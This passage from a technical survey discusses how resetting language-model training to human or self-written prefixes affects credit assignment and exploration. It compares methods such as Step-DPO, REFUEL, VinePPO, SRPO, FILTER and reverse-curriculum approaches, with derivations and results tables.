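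These results are compatible with the hard example. Kang notes that KL-regularised training can change the probability of a response by a factor of at most e^(2B/β), where B is the largest absolute reward. With B = 1 and β = 0.05, this factor is about 2 × 10¹⁷, so a bound that grows slowly with the number of rounds can still have a very large constant. Whether the difficulty appears in practice depends on how rare good responses are under the reference model, and they seem fairly common for short Reddit summaries.

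Resets should then help most on difficult prompts. Chang and colleagues come close to testing this on CommonGen by comparing prompts with three concepts to prompts with more. They describe the result inconsistently. The text lists PPO++ among the methods that lose little on the harder prompts, but the figure caption lists it among those with an evident gap.

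## What can be learned by comparing several continuations of one prefix?

Resetting to a prefix can help a learner in two ways. It can start the learner in a state where success is more likely, which reduces the exploration needed. It also lets the learner continue the same prefix several times, which helps with credit assignment because differences in the results must come from what the learner wrote after the prefix.

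Credit assignment is a problem even for a model that often succeeds. *InT* explains that training on the final answer alone penalises correct steps in a failed attempt and rewards useless steps in a successful one.

A human prefix can provide both benefits, but a prefix that the model has just written can usually provide only credit assignment. Let V(x) be the model's chance of success from the bare prompt, and V(x, u) its chance after a prefix u. If the model wrote u itself, then on average

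V(x) = E[ V(x, u) ]

because writing a prefix and then continuing it is just an ordinary attempt. A model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts also solves it once in a thousand attempts, on average, after its own prefixes.

Starting several attempts from one such prefix can even make a success harder to find. Suppose half of the model's openings contain a fatal mistake, and the model succeeds 20% of the time after the others. Eight fresh attempts include at least one success 57% of the time, while eight continuations of a single random opening do so only 42% of the time. Setlur and colleagues avoid this problem by keeping only the openings of successful attempts, but the model first has to find those successes. Experiments with the model's own prefixes therefore show how much of the benefit of resets can be had without human text.

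### A shared prefix cancels in the DPO loss

DPO compares two complete responses. When both begin with the same prefix u, its loss depends only on the continuations. For a response made of u and a continuation c, the log-ratio splits into two parts:

log( π(u, c | x) / π_ref(u, c | x) ) = log( π(u | x) / π_ref(u | x) ) + log( π(c | x, u) / π_ref(c | x, u) )

The first part is the same for the preferred and the rejected response, so it disappears when DPO subtracts one from the other:

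loss = −log σ( β log( π(c⁺ | x, u) / π_ref(c⁺ | x, u) ) − β log( π(c⁻ | x, u) / π_ref(c⁻ | x, u) ) )

Suppose two summaries both begin *My landlord kept my whole deposit over a*, and the log-ratio is 2.0 for this opening, 0.5 for the preferred ending and −0.3 for the rejected one. The totals are 2.5 and 1.7, which differ by 0.8, and they would still differ by 0.8 if the opening's log-ratio were 20.

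The cancellation has the same effect as masking the prefix in a pure reset, so the model doesn't directly learn to write the opening. Ordinary DPO behaves this way whenever two responses start with the same words. Methods that use shared prefixes do this by design and control where the responses diverge.

*GPO* (2025) proves that DPO on these pairs has the same solution as likelihood training on the reference model's text, with each step weighted by exp(A/β), where A is the step's advantage. At β = 0.1, a step with an advantage of 0.2 gets about 7.4 times the weight of an average step. The proof assumes that the reference model writes the prefix and both possible next steps, and that the preference between the steps depends on their advantages. The method built on this idea beat plain DPO on all seven scores in the paper's comparison, by 1.1 to 6.7 points.

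### Diverging at the first mistake

Lai, Tian and colleagues (2024), in *Step-DPO*, build pairs that diverge at the model's first mistake in a maths problem:

1. The model solves problems in numbered steps, and the trainer keeps the attempts with wrong answers.
2. GPT-4 or a person finds the first wrong step in each, which becomes the rejected step.
3. The model continues several times from the correct steps before it. The preferred step is the first step of a continuation that reaches the right answer.
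4. The trainer applies the DPO loss to these two steps alone.

They argue that ordinary DPO does little for long solutions because it rejects the whole of a failed answer, including the correct steps at the start. With 5,000 training examples for each method, accuracy on the MATH benchmark was:

| Model | Before | DPO | Step-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2, 7 billion parameters | 54.8% | 55.0% | 55.8% |
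| Qwen2, 72 billion parameters | 61.7% | 62.5% | 64.1% |

The test has 5,000 problems, so the standard error of a difference between two scores is about one percentage point if their errors are independent. Step-DPO's lead over DPO suggests a real difference for the larger model, but could easily be due to chance for the smaller one. Doubling the data to about 10,000 pairs brought the larger model to 64.7% and left the smaller one at 55.8%.

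Lai and colleagues also tried using preferred steps that GPT-4 had corrected. The 7-billion-parameter model then reached only 55.1%, which they attribute to the difficulty of learning text to which the model assigns low probability. But the model's own steps formed the prefix in both versions, so this doesn't test human prefixes. Step-DPO still uses outside knowledge, because GPT-4 or a person has to find the error.

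*CPL* (2024) argues that pairs built around the first error may be more accurate but cover too few of the possible solutions. It instead adds estimates of each step's advantage to the DPO loss. *Full-Step-DPO* (2025) trains on every step, using scores from a process reward model, a network that rates individual steps.

### Does it matter who wrote the shared prefix?

Research on dialogue has directly compared stored prefixes with ones the model generated itself. In dialogue, the prefix is the conversation so far, and the reward model scores only the finished conversation. *Regressing the Relative Future* (Gao, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) introduces REFUEL, an algorithm for working out how much each reply contributed to that score.

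Write s for the conversation so far, y for a reply, and Q(s, y) for the expected final reward if the current policy π gives that reply and then continues. The best update that stays close to π is

π_new(y | s) = π(y | s) exp( η Q(s, y) ) / Z(s)

where η sets the size of the update. Z(s) is a sum over every possible reply, which is impossible to calculate. But it is the same for any two replies to the same conversation, so it cancels:

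(1/η) × [ log( π_new(y | s) / π(y | s) ) − log( π_new(y′ | s) / π(y′ | s) ) ] = Q(s, y) − Q(s, y′)

REFUEL plays a conversation to the end, resets to one of its turns, and plays it out again from there. The difference between the two final rewards is an unbiased estimate of the right-hand side, and REFUEL fits the left-hand side to it by least squares. If the rewards are 2.0 for y and 1.5 for y′, and η is 1, the target is to multiply the odds of y against y′ by e^0.5, or about 1.65. One pair gives a noisy estimate because the user's later messages vary, but the noise averages out over many pairs.

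Gao and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B on conversations of up to five turns, with a larger Llama model playing the user. They compared REFUEL with versions of DPO, REBEL and RLOO. REBEL uses the same least-squares update as REFUEL, and RLOO is a policy-gradient method that uses the other response's reward as a baseline. On 500 prompts, GPT-4 compared each trained model's conversations with the starting model's. The table gives win rates averaged over the five turns.

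| Conversation so far | Replies in training | Turns trained | RLOO | DPO | REBEL update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored | Stored | Last | 46.4% | 45.8% | 46.7% |
| Stored | Model's own | Last | 44.3% | 51.6% | 51.5% |
| Model's own | Model's own | Last | 48.0% | 53.7% | 54.2% |
| Stored | Model's own | Any | 50.2% | 52.7% | 54.2% |
| Model's own | Model's own | Any | – | – | 56.6% (REFUEL) |

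The second and third rows differ only in who wrote the prefix, and the model's own prefixes did better in all three comparisons, by 2.0 to 3.7 points. They also did better in all four such comparisons in further tests with fixed user questions, by 0.5 to 3.0 points. None of the seven gaps is large.

REFUEL did worse than the version with stored prefixes at the first turn (55.2% against 58.3%) but better by the fifth (58.6% against 54.6%). That makes sense if the model's conversations drift further from the stored ones with every turn.

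A much larger gap, on fixed questions from UltraInteract, a dataset of reasoning dialogues, is harder to interpret. REFUEL won 79.6% of comparisons, while the any-turn version with stored prefixes won only 34.4%. A version trained only on the last turn after stored prefixes won 70.4%, so the stored prefixes can't fully explain the gap.

These results don't contradict DR-PO's gain from human summaries, because the stored dialogues weren't necessarily better than what the model would have written, and the DR-PO study didn't compare sources of prefixes.

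REFUEL resets to the learner's own prefixes, so its theory guarantees only that the learner can match any policy whose states the learner itself visits often enough. Gao and colleagues say such a method shouldn't be expected to match the best possible policy, because it doesn't explore strategically. In the lock, comparing two continuations after 19 correct presses is useful only once the learner has reached that state, which a random presser almost never does.

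### Measuring the value of a half-finished answer

With more than two continuations, a trainer can estimate how good a state is without comparing particular responses. Kazemnejad and colleagues (2024), in *VinePPO*, replace PPO's critic with the average reward of K fresh continuations from a prefix s:

V(s) ≈ (1/K) × Σ Rₖ

where Rₖ is the reward of the kth continuation. Suppose the model solves a problem in six of eight continuations from the text before a certain step, and in two of eight from the text after it. The estimated value falls from 0.75 to 0.25, so the step has an estimated advantage of −0.5. The update should make this step less likely, and it can leave the steps before it alone if the value was steady until then.

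Kazemnejad and colleagues found that PPO's critic often misjudged the values of prefixes in mathematics and was barely better than chance at ranking possible next steps. VinePPO beat PPO on several maths tasks. If the critic is that inaccurate, even resetting to random prefixes of the model's own outputs could help PPO by providing better value estimates.

The averages need many continuations to be precise. With eight continuations and a true success rate of 50%, the standard error is about 0.18 for one value and about 0.25 for the difference between two. A step that changes the chance of success by 0.1 would therefore be very hard to detect in a single comparison. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) counts K extra continuations for each of the L positions evaluated, so an answer with ten steps and K = 8 needs 80. It also warns that the estimate is unbiased only for the way the trainer restarts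 the model, since feeding the text back in can give slightly different results from resuming the original computation. *TPPO* (2026) instead trains a better critic, without any extra continuations.

Neither way of estimating values solves the exploration problem. If every attempt and every continuation fails, all the estimates are zero, and VinePPO gets no more learning signal than GRPO.

### Resetting to the model's own mistake

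Evaluating every step is expensive, so it would help to know where to reset. Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning*, compare random cut points with cut points that the model chooses. Random-Reset Policy Optimization (RRPO) and Self-Reset Policy Optimization (SRPO) differ only in step 3:

1. The model attempts a problem in separate reasoning steps until an attempt fails. The trainer sets this attempt aside.
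2. The trainer collects four other attempts from the bare prompt.
3. The trainer cuts the failed attempt. RRPO cuts before a random step. SRPO tells the model that its answer was wrong, asks for the number of the first bad step, and cuts just before that step.
4. The model writes four continuations from the cut.
5. The trainer calculates GRPO's advantages separately for the two groups and masks the shared prefix.

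SRPO needs a checker to identify failed attempts, but it doesn't need a reference solution or a second model. *InT* uses a human solution to find and correct the bad step, then trains the model on the correction by supervised fine-tuning.

### What the theorem says about targeted resets

Samanta and colleagues study a version of conservative policy iteration that resets only to "improvable" states, where some action has an advantage of at least τ. Let p be the share of visited states that are improvable, H the number of steps, and R the largest reward at one step. N₀ combines factors that are the same for both methods, including the number of possible actions.

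| Resets | Samples needed per update | Guaranteed gain per update |
|---|---|---|
| Random | N₀ / (τ²p²) | τ²p² / (8HR) |
| Improvable states only | N₀ / τ² | τ²p / (16HR) |

Targeting therefore reduces the samples by a factor of 1/p² and increases the guaranteed gain by a factor of 1/p, apart from a constant of one half.

Suppose one visited state in 20 is improvable, so p = 0.05, and the best action there has an advantage of 0.2. If nothing can be gained elsewhere, the average over all states is 0.01. Random resets therefore have to estimate a quantity 20 times smaller than targeted resets do, with about the same noise, so they need 20² = 400 times as many samples. With H = 20 and R = 1, the guaranteed gain per update is about 0.0000006 with random resets and 0.000006 with the targeted method, a factor of 10 instead of 20 because of the constant. The gain is larger because the targeted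 method changes the policy only at improvable states, which makes a larger step safe.

If half of the states are improvable, targeting reduces the number of samples needed by only a factor of four and doesn't raise the guaranteed gain. Samanta and colleagues construct an example in which random resets need 1/p² samples. With fewer samples, the estimated advantage is zero or negative at least 18% of the time, even though the true advantage is positive. This result applies to the simple averaging estimator in their analysis and doesn't rule out a better method that uses random resets.

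The theorem assumes an oracle that identifies improvable states. If a fraction p of the learner's states are improvable, finding one takes 1/p checks on average. In the lock, a state reached by random pressing is improvable at τ = 0.2 only after 18 or 19 correct presses and no wrong ones. The learner would have to check about 3.5 million of its own states to find one, so the search is still exponential, although each check takes less compute than a full episode. If p is zero, the algorithm makes no update.

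### How well did self-chosen resets work?

Samanta and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-14B and OLMo-3-7B on 400 olympiad maths problems and tested them on ten benchmarks in mathematics, science and commonsense reasoning. All methods used roughly eight attempts per problem. SRPO had the best result on seven benchmarks with Qwen and on six with OLMo. The table shows some of the accuracies in percent, with the standard deviation over three training runs.

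| Benchmark | Model | Before | GRPO | RRPO | SRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad maths | Qwen | 26.0 | 25.0 ± 1.5 | 25.7 ± 0.9 | 25.5 ± 1.2 |
| StrategyQA | Qwen | 71.4 | 69.5 ± 2.8 | 69.6 ± 3.9 | 74.9 ± 0.2 |
| StrategyQA | OLMo | 55.0 | 62.0 ± 4.6 | 68.1 ± 0.1 | 66.6 ± 2.5 |
| CommonsenseQA | Qwen | 65.8 | 66.1 ± 16.7 | 77.7 ± 2.3 | 80.6 ± 0.9 |
| CommonsenseQA | OLMo | 72.2 | 72.3 ± 0.6 | 56.9 ± 25.7 | 74.8 ± 1.0 |
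| Physics | Qwen | 26.6 | 26.9 ± 6.8 | 39.8 ± 13.0 | 45.5 ± 11.8 |
| Physics | OLMo | 45.4 | 42.3 ± 5.4 | 33.9 ± 12.1 | 54.5 ± 2.0 |

Qwen didn't improve on olympiad maths, the kind of problem used for training, but gained 19 points in physics. The 400 maths problems probably didn't teach it much physics. Training may have made it better at working in separate steps and finishing with an answer in the required form. RRPO did much better than GRPO in some comparisons and much worse in others, though Samanta and colleagues describe the two as comparable. Some methods also varied enormously between runs. SRPO's lead is fairly consistent across benchmarks, but its size is uncertain because each method was run only three times.

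Making four of the eight attempts from the bare prompt and four from one self-chosen cut worked best. Making all eight after resets, whether from one cut or two, did worse on most benchmarks. Practice from the bare prompt apparently still helped, even though the model had written the prefixes itself.

The coding experiment comes closer to measuring how much training is saved. OLMo trained on 383 programming problems from LiveCodeBench, with some of each problem's tests held back for evaluation. SRPO reached the same pass rates as GRPO two to three times faster and ended with higher ones, while RRPO learned at about the same speed as GRPO. SRPO processed 8% more tokens than GRPO, but its training took 1.5 times as long because the continuations could not start until the failed attempt was finished. If "two to three times faster" refers to training steps, SRPO was about 1.3 to 2 times faster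 in actual time.

SRPO's gain depends on how well the model finds its errors. Samanta and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 identify the first error in failed programming attempts, and about half of the model's cuts came before that error. After those cuts, at least one of the four continuations succeeded 28.7% of the time, compared with 16.3% when the prefix included the error. Part of that difference may be because a model is better at finding its mistakes on problems it can nearly solve.

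Half is also a modest success rate, since a random cut would avoid the error about as often if errors typically came in the middle of an attempt. SRPO may do better than RRPO because its cuts are closer to the error, or because they come earlier on average than random cuts. A run with random cuts drawn from the same distribution of positions as SRPO's would help to separate these explanations.

### How much can a model gain without a human prefix?

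On problems the model sometimes solves, own-prefix resets can make learning perhaps two or three times faster if the model can tell roughly where it went wrong. That gain comes from credit assignment, because SRPO's resets didn't make success more common. At the start of the coding run, only 3.9% of the continuations passed, a lower rate than from the bare prompt. In 87.5% of the groups, all four continuations had the same result, so those groups provided no gradient. By the end of the run, the pass rate had risen to 12.5% and the share of groups without a gradient had fallen to 65.6%.

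Like DR-PO, RRPO cuts responses at random points and trains on shorter continuations, but it didn't speed up learning in the coding experiment. This makes it less likely that shorter episodes alone explain DR-PO's gain. The evidence is weak, however, because RRPO's prefixes came from failed attempts and its reward came from program tests instead of a preference model.

A perfect error-finder could also reduce the exploration needed. If someone told the lock learner its first wrong press after every failure, it could correct that press, and would open the lock after about ten failures on average. This needs no demonstration, but the error-finder has to know the right sequence. A language model can be the error-finder only when it recognises a mistake more easily than it avoids one. SRPO also uses the error-finder just once per attempt, so at least one continuation must still get all the remaining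 steps right. If none does, the model has no success to compare with its failures. A human prefix that already contains the difficult step could still lead it to a first success.

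## Do resets help when the reward is learned from demonstrations during training?

In preference training, the trainer usually fits the reward model once and then keeps it fixed while the policy learns. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from demonstrations instead of comparisons, and its reward keeps changing:

1. The learner acts with its current policy.
2. The trainer adjusts the reward function so that the demonstrations score higher than the learner's behaviour.
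3. The trainer retrains the policy to score well under the new reward, then returns to step 1.

The loop ends when no candidate reward function separates the learner from the expert by much. Step 3 is a full reinforcement learning problem, so speeding it up shortens every round. Suppose the reward in the 20-press lock changes 100 times and the learner searches from scratch each time. Random search needs about 105 million episodes in total, while working backwards from the expert's states needs 4,000. The ratio is the same as in a single round, but the difference is 100 times larger.

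Practical algorithms rarely search from scratch each round. The widely used GAIL (generative adversarial imitation learning) alternates small updates to the reward and the policy, so the learner keeps most of what it has learned. Ren, Swamy and colleagues (2024) point out in *Hybrid Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that such an algorithm may still have to solve the hard search at least once. In their runs, the reward also kept shifting to new differences between the learner and the expert. Resets should therefore save between one search in total and one search per round.

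### FILTER on simulated robots

Swamy and colleagues designed FILTER to make step 3 more efficient. With probability α, an episode starts from a random point in a demonstration, and otherwise it starts normally. They tested it on five simulated control tasks, three in which a robot walks, runs or hops and two in which a four-legged robot crosses a large maze. In the first three tasks, each learner had 25 demonstrations. Behavioural cloning, the robot equivalent of supervised fine-tuning, matches the expert with that much data, so they made these tasks harder by sometimes replacing the learner's action with a random one.

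FILTER found good policies significantly faster than the same algorithm without resets in four of the five tasks, over ten runs each. For locomotion, α = 0.5 worked better than α = 1, perhaps because the learner also has to get from its own starting position to the expert's states, for instance by accelerating before it copies the expert's gait. Lowering α during training did no better than keeping it at 0.5. In the mazes, where exploration is harder, α = 1 worked best. If text generation is more like locomotion than like the mazes, a trainer should keep some episodes that start from the bare prompt, which the main DR-PO experiments did not do.

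In the mazes, both FILTER and its baseline also began with a policy pretrained by cloning, and about half of their policy updates used demonstration data. Since both had this help, FILTER's lead still reflects the resets, and at least one of the two mazes must be among the four successes. But when Ren and colleagues ran FILTER in the large maze without demonstration data in the updates, it scored zero, so expert resets alone were not enough within that experiment's budget.

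### Why train the reward on whole episodes?

After a reset, the learner produces only the ending of an episode. Swamy and colleagues found that training the reward by comparing whole episodes worked better than comparing only the learner's ending with the expert's, and they prove that whole episodes give a less noisy estimate of the gap between learner and expert.

The gap can be written in two ways. One runs the learner from the start and compares its reward at each step with the expert's. The other takes each step t in turn, samples two endings from the expert's state at t, and adds up the differences. The second sum contains far more noisy terms, because an ending from an early step includes nearly all the later ones. If each step's reward has variance σ² and is independent of the others, the variances over T steps are

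whole episodes: 2Tσ²,  endings: T(T − 1)σ²

With 20 steps, that is 40σ² for whole episodes and 380σ² for endings.

FILTER therefore has to run extra episodes from the ordinary start to train the reward. It ran four of them for every 5,000 steps of practice, and each could last up to 1,000 steps. The learning curves count only the practice steps. The baseline ran the same extra episodes to keep the comparison fair, although it could have reused its practice episodes, which were already complete. Against a baseline that did so, FILTER might have to learn up to 1.8 times as fast per practice step to match it over the same total number of steps. A trainer working with text would also need extra episodes, because even if every practice episode began with a human prefix, training the reward would still require complete responses written from the bare prompt.

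### Expert data without resets

A real robot can't be reset to the middle of a backflip, so roboticists have looked for other ways to use demonstrations in step 3. Many control algorithms keep past steps in a replay buffer and learn from random samples of it. Wu and Choudhury (2024), in *Accelerating Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Expert Bootstrapping*, added the expert's steps to these samples, making them half of each training batch. They also tried using the expert's next action to estimate the value of an expert state, because a weak policy's poor choice of action can make a good state look bad.

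The table shows how many iterations, of 5,000 practice steps each, the learner needed to reach 70% of the expert's performance.

| Simulated robot | No expert data in step 3 | Expert steps in the buffer | Buffer and expert's next action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 126 | 83 | 7 |
| HalfCheetah | 245 | 234 | 115 |
| Walker2d | 296 | 160 | 88 |
| Ant | 242 | 129 | 93 |

The buffer alone made learning 1.05 to 1.9 times faster, and the two changes together made it 2.1 to 18 times faster. Batches with 25%, 50% or 75% expert steps worked about equally well. Using only expert steps was worse, probably because nothing lowered the estimated value of bad actions.

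The buffer doesn't stop the learner from exploring places the expert never went. Wu and colleagues addressed this with pessimism, which gives a low value to any action the stored data don't support. With their main variant, learners settled at 90% of the expert's performance 1.5 to 5.6 times faster than with the buffer alone, but two of the three other variants were slower than the buffer alone on HalfCheetah. In a small maze, learners with pessimism reached 97% of the expert's score, compared with 74% for cloning and 21% for the buffer alone.

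Ren and colleagues directly compared this kind of approach with resets. Their method HyPE trains the policy on a mixture of expert and learner data. HyPER also learns a simulator of the environment and resets to expert states inside it. Both beat FILTER on locomotion, which Ren and colleagues attribute to the expert's actions, since FILTER's resets use only the expert's states. In the large maze, HyPE alone did worse than cloning, but HyPE with resets did better. HyPER matched cloning with about a tenth of the interaction that HyPE with resets needed. So resets and expert actions each helped in a way the other didn't.

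Training on text doesn't need HyPER's learned simulator, because a trainer can reset to any prefix. Ren and colleagues recommend FILTER when resets to any state are possible. But the likelihood loss on human text and the KL penalty towards a fine-tuned model are already simple counterparts to the other methods. Resets would have to improve on these to be worth using.

### Learning from demonstrations of text

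Some of the work on text has no episodes to reset. Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024), in *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, mainly studied a method called IQLearn, which learns the reward implicitly. In their version, the loss for each token a of a human text, following the text so far s, is

−log π(a | s) + λ [ v(s) + log π(a | s) − γ v(s′) ]²

The first term is the supervised loss. The second ties the token's probability to the change in estimated value v between state s and the next state s′, where γ discounts later values and λ sets the strength of the term. Every training state comes from a human text, as in teacher forcing.

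IQLearn was slightly more accurate than supervised fine-tuning and produced more varied text. Adding samples from the model itself barely changed accuracy on school maths problems but increased variety. With a 3-billion-parameter model, generating a batch took 1.8 seconds, on top of 1.4 seconds for the update. The paper suggests that the model's own samples add little accuracy because a language model cannot delete a wrong token, so it has less chance than a robot to learn how to recover.

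That argument is weaker for reasoning models, which can correct themselves before they answer. In *Escaping the Verifier*, Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025) train such models with a method called RARO. The policy starts from the question alone and writes out its reasoning and an answer. A discriminator, called the critic, then compares that answer with an expert's and either picks one as the expert's or declares a tie. The policy is rewarded when the critic mistakes its answer for the expert's. The same language model serves as both policy and critic, and it continues to be trained in both roles.

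The table compares RARO with supervised fine-tuning and with training on a verifiable reward. In Countdown, the model must combine four numbers with arithmetic to make 24. DeepMath is a collection of general mathematics problems. The poetry figures are win rates against the expert's poem, as judged by GPT-5.

| Task and model size | Before | Supervised fine-tuning | RARO | Verifiable reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
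| Countdown, 1.5 billion | 2.0% | 40.7% | 54.4% | 57.7% |
| DeepMath, 7 billion | 44.2% | 42.3% | 57.5% | 66.2% |
| Poetry, 7 billion | 1.2% | 5.9% | 25.0% | – |

In Countdown, the model learned to try a combination, reject it when the result was too high, and try another. On DeepMath with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, accuracy fell from 41.3% to 36.9% when the discriminator judged each answer alone instead of comparing it with an expert answer.

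A larger discriminator may make that comparison unnecessary. *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues, 2026) trains a separate discriminator that receives the prompt and one final answer. The reward is the discriminator's estimated probability that the answer is a reference answer. Every episode again starts from the prompt. This method matched training on a verifiable reward in multiplication, a coding version of Countdown and a chemistry task. In the coding task, training with a 32-billion-parameter discriminator did better than training on the verifiable reward after 4,000 steps, but this run was longer than the verifiable-reward runs.

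*Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar, 2025) uses demonstrations that include the expert's working. The policy also starts from the prompt, and it beat supervised fine-tuning in seven of nine combinations of model and task when using the best reward setting for each. The method labels a model's solution as good if its answer matches the demonstration's, so on maths problems the training signal is close to a verifiable reward.

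None of these results needed a human prefix, which limits how much resets could have added. On DeepMath, the 7-billion-parameter model succeeded in 44% of attempts without one, so a perfect prefix would make success only about 2.3 times as common on average. The average includes problems that the model never solves, and resets might help much more on those. On Countdown, a perfect prefix could make success up to 50 times as common, but training from the prompt still worked.

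Resets are also hard to apply to RARO and the method of Bou and colleagues, because both learn from final answers alone and so have no expert working to cut into prefixes. A trainer could ask a model to invent working that leads to each expert answer. When Cai and colleagues fine-tuned on invented working of this kind, the model scored only 12.5% on Countdown, compared with 40.7% after fine-tuning on the answers alone. On DeepMath, the 7-billion-parameter model did better with invented working (48.6%) than with answers alone (42.3%), so invented working may be good enough to use for resets in some tasks but not in others.

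### When half of the response is human

A preference-trained reward model is at least meant to measure quality, whereas a discriminator learns to tell human-written responses from model-written ones. After a reset, a human has written the beginning of the response and the model has written the rest. The discriminator may score the response well because of its human-written beginning, however bad the ending is.

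A simple calculation shows the problem. Suppose a perfect discriminator has trained on equal numbers of human and model responses, and D is the probability it gives to "human". For a prefix u and a continuation c, with p for the distribution of human text,

log( D / (1 − D) ) = log( p(u | x) / π(u | x) ) + log( p(c | x, u) / π(c | x, u) )

Suppose people are about 400 times as likely as the model to open a summary with *My landlord kept my whole deposit over a*. The opening then contributes +6. If one of the model's endings contributes −1 and a worse one −3, the totals are 5 and 3, and D is 0.993 and 0.953. Without the opening's contribution, D would be 0.27 and 0.05. The human opening therefore reduces the gap between the two endings' scores from 0.22 to 0.04.

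GRPO can rescale the smaller gap when it divides by the group's standard deviation, but this also magnifies any noise in the scores. Using the log-odds as the reward avoids the compression, because the opening adds 6 to both endings' rewards and GRPO removes this 6 when it subtracts the average. Fanconi and colleagues use log-odds. Bou and colleagues chose the probability because it made training more stable, and they note that log-odds have no upper limit and can produce very noisy updates.

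If the trainer compares responses that have human openings with responses written entirely by the model, even a poor continuation can also look better than average just because of its opening. Comparing only continuations of the same prefix avoids this.

Real discriminators may also weigh the evidence unevenly. Bou and colleagues suggest that their discriminator relies first on surface features such as length and wording, and shifts to deeper ones as the policy learns to match those. A human-written opening already has the right surface features, so early in training, when resets should help most, the score might hardly depend on the ending.

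This difficulty mostly doesn't arise for FILTER's robots. The reward function scores each step separately, so after a reset the learner collects reward only for its own steps, and a robot's position and speed don't show whether the learner or the demonstrator brought it there. In text, the state contains everything written so far. If a discriminator scored every token, the human tokens' scores could be left out of the total, but those tokens would still influence the later scores. Token-level scoring has also been unreliable. With Qwen2.5-7B on school maths problems, Fanconi and colleagues reached 85.8% with one score per solution and 38.4% with a score for every token.

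A trainer could instead add half-human responses to the discriminator's training data and label them as the model's. Human openings would then appear under both labels, so the discriminator would rely on them less. But it might learn to detect where the human text ends and the model's begins, which would reward the model for matching the human author's style instead of for writing a good ending. Fanconi and colleagues try to prevent a similar problem by labelling solutions by quality. They label model solutions that reach the expert's answer as good and expert solutions with deliberately inserted errors as bad. This scheme could easily include half-human solutions, but it wouldn't work for half-human poems because they have no answer to check.

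RARO's pairwise comparison suggests another solution, which is to show the discriminator the human ending and the model's ending after the same prefix, so that the prefix gives no clue about which is which. This resembles the comparison of endings that Swamy and colleagues found noisier. The discriminator would also learn nothing about the openings that the model writes itself, so some comparisons of complete responses would still be necessary.

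### The missing experiment

No published study appears to test expert resets inside this loop for a language model. A good test would use demonstrations with full working, on problems that the model rarely solves from the prompt. A program would check the answers for evaluation only. With the same model and type of discriminator throughout, the trainer could compare four runs:

- Every episode starts from the bare prompt.
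- Half of the episodes start from an expert prefix.
- Half start from a prefix of the same length that the model wrote, to show whether the expert's text matters or only the shorter episodes.
- Every episode starts from the bare prompt, with an added likelihood loss on the demonstrations, to show whether expert text is more useful as a starting point or as something to imitate.

The measure would be the number of tokens that the policy and discriminator process before the policy reaches a target accuracy when starting from the bare prompt. Repeating the first two runs with a fixed reward would show whether resets save more tokens when the reward keeps changing, as the nested loop suggests.

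The discriminator needs its own test, which requires much less computation. In this test, the discriminator scores model-written endings that follow sensibly from both a human opening and a model-written one, scoring each ending once after each opening. If the human opening raises every score by about the same amount on the log-odds scale, comparing continuations of the same prefix is enough to remove the bias. If good and bad endings receive nearly the same score after a human opening, the resets would give the policy almost nothing to learn from.

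## Where should a response be cut, and should the model also imitate the prefix?

In mathematics and programming, a program can check the final answer and give the same reward regardless of who wrote the prefix. A human prefix therefore doesn't distort the score as it can with a discriminator. The trainer still has to choose where to cut the response. If the cut is late, the model usually succeeds but has little left to learn, and if it is too early, the model may never succeed.

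GRPO learns from a group of attempts only if some succeed and others fail. If each attempt succeeds with probability q, a group of eight has mixed results with probability

1 − q⁸ − (1 − q)⁸

Suppose a solution has ten steps and the model gets each one right half the time. From the bare prompt, q is about 0.001, and fewer than 1% of groups are mixed. With three steps left, 66% of groups are mixed, and with one step left, 99% are. But once the model gets the last step right 99% of the time, a cut just before that step produces a mixed group only 8% of the time. The most useful cut therefore moves towards the prompt during training, and its position differs between problems.

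### Mixing the stages

In *Training Large Language Models for Reasoning through Reverse Curriculum Reinforcement Learning*, Xi, Chen and colleagues (2024) began with a backward schedule like MIXER's. They cut each correct solution at five or six places, at line breaks where possible, and trained on the latest cuts first. Accuracy dropped sharply whenever training moved to an earlier cut. Their final method, R3, therefore mixes all the cuts throughout training. It uses PPO and trains only on the tokens the model writes after the cut.

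Llama2-7B was first fine-tuned on solutions of the same kind, then trained with each method. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, it scored 44.7% with ordinary reinforcement learning, 47.7% with the staged version and 50.5% with R3. Averaged over eight reasoning tasks, the staged version beat ordinary reinforcement learning by 1.3 points, and R3 beat it by about four. When three different models solved GSM8K by writing programs, R3 added 3.2 to 5.8 points.

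Removing the earliest cuts from the mixture lowered performance the most, and removing the latest ones made little difference. That fits the calculation above, since late cuts soon stop producing mixed results. Xi and colleagues also tried giving larger rewards for successes that started further from the answer, but this lowered the GSM8K score to between 42% and 45%.

### A separate cut for each problem

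R3 treats an easy problem and a hard one alike. AdaBack, the method of Amani, Lotfi and colleagues (2025), in *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales*, instead keeps an interval from lo to hi for every problem, initially from 0 to 1. It draws a number ρ at random from the interval and reveals that share of the stored solution. If r is the average reward of the attempts that follow and τ is a fixed threshold, the update is

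if r < τ:  lo ← ρ

if r ≥ τ:  hi ← ρ, lo ← 0

Suppose τ is 0.5, the first draw reveals 60% of a solution, and six of eight attempts succeed. The next draw is then between 0% and 60%. If it comes out at 20% and every attempt fails, the one after that is between 20% and 60%. Occasionally the algorithm reveals nothing, so that the model also trains from the bare prompt. AdaBack has two weaknesses. The upper limit, hi, never rises, so a lucky success after a short prefix could permanently leave a problem with prefixes that are too short. And in a large dataset, each problem comes up too rarely for its own interval to adapt, so AdaBack has to rely on a running average over all problems.

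The most striking result comes from an artificial task that resembles the lock. The prompt is a string of 16 bits. At each of 16 steps, the model writes one bit of its choice and then a check bit. The check bit must be 1 if there is an odd number of ones among the chosen bit, the matching prompt bit and the previous check bit, and 0 otherwise. A model that guesses the check bits at random gets them all right once in 65,536 attempts on average. Unlike in the lock, the answer depends on the prompt, so memorising sequences doesn't help.

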